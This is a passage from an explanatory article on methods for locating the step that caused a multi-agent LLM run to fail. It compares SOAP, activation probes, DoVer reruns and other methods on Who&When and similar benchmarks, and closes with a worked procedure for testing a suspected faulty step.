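The results on Who&When are less convincing. OAT's three most suspicious steps included the labeled one in 45% of runs. Three different random steps would include it in about 41%, since a single random step was right in 13.7%. OAT's complete ranking was clearly better than random, but a developer would read the top of the list. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* reports an exact-step accuracy of only 17% on short runs and 10% on long ones.

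That paper's own method, SOAP, learns from failed runs without step labels. It finds the main patterns in the activations of all steps and gives a high score $S$ to steps that match a chosen group of patterns poorly. But later steps may look more suspicious than the original error because they inherit it. SOAP therefore passes some of their suspicion back to the steps on which they depend:

$$\tilde S_i = S_i + \gamma\,\frac{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}\,S_t}{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}}$$

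Here $w_{i,t}$ measures how much the model attends to step $i$ when it processes the later step $t$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. In the shop run, steps 4 and 5 would make step 2 more suspect, because both depend on the order chosen in step 2.

With activations from Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP found the responsible step in 48% of short runs and 34% of long ones. The method still relies on some labels, because the researchers used labeled runs to choose $\gamma$, the patterns and the parts of the model to read. By their stated split, they used about 25 short runs and 12 long ones. A team setting up the method the same way would need a similar number of its own labeled failures.

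### Reading activations with a probe

Zheng, Wu and colleagues asked whether small models' activations contain information about which step is faulty, even when the models answer incorrectly. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to score how likely each step is to be the faulty one, using the model's activations at the end of that step. The highest-scoring step is the prediction.

The probes were far more accurate than the same models' answers. Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters named the right step in at most 14% of the short runs with any prompt, while a probe on its activations found it in 48%. On the long runs, the figures were 7% and 29%. Zheng, Wu and colleagues conclude that the models contain information that their answers do not reflect.

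The comparison doesn't prove this, because the probes learned from labeled runs and the prompted models did not. A probe could have learned patterns in how the annotators assigned blame. For example, the web agent made more decisive errors than any other agent in Who&When's long runs, and activations probably reveal which agent is acting. A probe could therefore score higher by favoring that agent's steps, without recognizing any error. A probe trained only on each step's position and agent would show how much such patterns contribute to the score.

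A second experiment gives the conclusion some support. Zheng, Wu and colleagues looked for attention heads (components that select which earlier text to use) that focused on the faulty step, and for others that strongly influenced the model's answer. They then added a signal to the second group for the step the first group favored. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on short runs from 14% to 30%, but they again used labeled runs to choose the first group. Both techniques need access to a model's internals, so a company can't use them on a model it rents through an API.

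### Changing a step and running again

Unlike these methods, DoVer, a system by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, tests whether a correction would have saved the run. It divides a failed run into attempts, each beginning with a new plan, and uses a model to identify a suspected error in each. It then edits the plan or an instruction from the coordinating agent, resumes the run from that point three times, and records the results.

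In one test, the model's hypothesis was that the web agent had failed to open a file, although the agent had already opened it. DoVer instructed the agent to open the file, and the run still failed after the agent did so, which refuted the hypothesis. In another case, DoVer instructed the agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for this and scrolled down only once, so the failed rerun did not show whether the diagnosis was right.

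Such inconclusive results made up 58% and 67% of the tests on the two groups of Who&When tasks, and 29% of those on a set of easier tasks. They can still be useful. After the researchers gave the web agent a tool for jumping to the bottom of a page and improved its handling of PDF files, DoVer could solve three tasks whose results had been inconclusive.

After DoVer's edits, 17.6% of reruns succeeded on the Who&When tasks, 27.5% on the easier tasks and 49% on a set of mathematics problems. The main experiments don't include unchanged reruns, so it is unclear how many of these successes were due to luck. In Dubey's experiment, luck alone was enough to correct 16% of the wrong runs. Luck may matter even more on the mathematics problems, because the agents had solved 91% of them at the first attempt and some of the failures were probably chance slips.

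All 30 corrected runs in RootSE's test succeeded, so luck is a much less likely explanation there. But the annotators wrote the corrections, and replacing a faulty code edit with a correct one nearly does the agent's work for it.

Reruns also can't make up for a poor list of candidate steps. When Chen, Wang and colleagues let their judge rerun the system to test the steps it had flagged, the judge found the responsible step in about six more of the 220 runs if it had the task's correct answer, and three more if it didn't.

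### The results together

The table gives exact step accuracy for the main methods. Where two percentages appear under "yes and no", the first was measured with the correct answer provided and the second without it.

| Method and model | Data | Steps per run | Correct answer supplied? | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, GPT-4o (Zhang, Yin and colleagues) | Who&When, 126 short runs | At most 10 | Yes and no | 26%, 15% |
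| Same | Who&When, 58 long runs | 5–130 | Yes and no | 7%, 9% |
| Prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra (Zheng, Wu and colleagues) | Who&When, probably 63 short runs | Average 9 | Not stated | 52% |
| Prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 (same study) | Who&When, probably 28 long runs | Average 29 | Not stated | 39% |
| Probe, Qwen 2.5 7B (same study) | Same short and long runs | Averages 9 and 29 | Not stated | 48% short, 29% long |
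| Prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro (Qi and colleagues) | τ²-Bench, 400 runs | Average 29 | No | 52.5% |
| TrajDebug (same study) | SWE-Bench Pro, 86 runs | Average 120 | No | 24% |
| *DeFA*, GLM-5.2 | Who&When, all 184 runs | Up to 130 | Not among the listed inputs | 53% |
| AgentRx, GLM-5.2 (same study) | Same | Up to 130 | Not stated | 39% |
| FALAT, MiniMax 2.5 (Rafi and colleagues) | Who&When, 126 short runs | At most 10 | No | 46% |
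| FALAT, DeepSeek V3.2 (same study) | Who&When, 58 long runs | 5–130 | No | 29% |
| AgenTracer, 8B model (quoted in same study) | Who&When, short and long runs | Up to 130 | Not stated there | 37% short, 21% long |
| SOAP, Qwen3.5-9B (*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*) | Who&When, half of the runs | Up to 130 | No | 48% short, 34% long |
| TrajAudit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Wang, Xie and Huo) | RootSE, 102 runs | Average 52 | Yes and no | 49%, 52% |
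| Trace-reading agent (Chen, Wang and colleagues) | TraceElephant, 220 runs | Averages 21 and 29 in two of three systems | Yes and no | 30%, 26% |
| Same, with reruns | Same | Same | Yes and no | 33%, 28% |

The table can't be used to rank the methods, because they were tested with different models, on different runs and with different information. TraceElephant and Who&When also define the responsible step differently. Results for the same method can vary widely when other teams rerun it. Three other teams tested the causal-graph method from *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* with various models, and its scores on Who&When's long runs ranged from 2% to 19%. A fair comparison needs the same model and runs for every method, and preferably a team that didn't invent any of them.

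### Why the exact step is hard to find

A long failed run contains many errors that could plausibly have caused it to fail. Qi and colleagues had people label every error in 50 failed runs and found an average of 7.6 per run. The agents later repaired 62% of the errors that weren't decisive. An attribution method therefore has to track what happened to each error, not just list the errors.

Decisive errors are especially hard to find when they occur early in a run. In TraceElephant's runs of the Magentic-One system, the judge found 52% of the decisive errors that occurred in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. Most of this system's decisive errors occurred early. A bad plan may look reasonable until the agents act on it, while a failed download is visible at once.

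In the tests for *DeFA*, GLM-5.2 reading the whole log at once named the exact step in 18% of runs and came within one step in 47%. The model may often find the right place but miscount the steps, which would fit the earlier finding that numbering the steps and adding the annotators' guidance helps.

The same simple prompt came within three steps of the responsible one in 69% of runs, and DeFA did so in 72%. This is a lenient test on Who&When, because three steps either way makes a window of seven, which covers most of a ten-step run. RootSE is a better test, since its runs average 52 steps. There, a single reading of the log came within three steps in 52% of runs, and TrajAudit did so in 66%. A simple prompt can therefore help a developer find roughly the right part of the log, even when it can't identify the exact step.

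Doubtful labels also make the scores less reliable. A method can name a reasonable step and still be marked wrong, as the disputed Who&When labels showed. When a program inserts the error, there is little doubt about which step is responsible, but inserted errors seem easier to find than natural ones. Language models can also label natural failures, but a method that agrees with those labels may only be making the same mistakes as the labeling model.

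### Testing a suspected cause

On most of these datasets, a single attribution is right about half the time at best, so a developer should treat it as a hypothesis to test. The shop can first number the steps and ask a strong model for three candidates instead of one, with a quotation as evidence for each. It should then add any step that broke a fixed rule and the earlier steps that supplied information to the candidates. For the kettle run, the list would probably contain the lookup at step 2 and the cancellation at step 4.

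The developer then reads the input the agent had at each of these steps. At step 2, that was the customer's message and the list of orders. If the list wrongly showed order 4471 as a lamp, the tool needs fixing, and the developer doesn't need to rerun anything. If the list was correct, the suspected error is the agent's choice of order.

To test whether step 2 caused the failure, the shop's developer restores the state of the system just after that step, in a copy where the agent can't touch real orders. In one group of reruns, the agent continues with the kettle order it looked up. In the other, the developer replaces the lookup and its result with those for order 4417. Nothing else should differ between the groups. A hint such as "the customer means the lamp" would also help the agent at later steps, so a success wouldn't show that step 2 was the cause.

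Three reruns per group are hardly enough. Even if the correction had no effect and three of the six runs succeeded, all three successes would fall in the corrected group one time in 20. With ten reruns per group, nine successes in the corrected group against two in the unchanged group would be much stronger evidence, because chance alone would favor the corrected group at least that strongly less than once in 300 times. Wang, Xie and Huo put the cost of one coding run at nearly a dollar, so 20 reruns would cost about $20. That is reasonable for a recurring failure, but not for every flagged run.

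If many of the unchanged reruns succeed, the agent usually notices the wrong order, and the shop should find out why it didn't this time. If both the unchanged and the corrected reruns fail, either the developer suspected the wrong step or the run contains another error that is enough to make it fail. The developer can then test the next suspected step, and after that correct two steps together.
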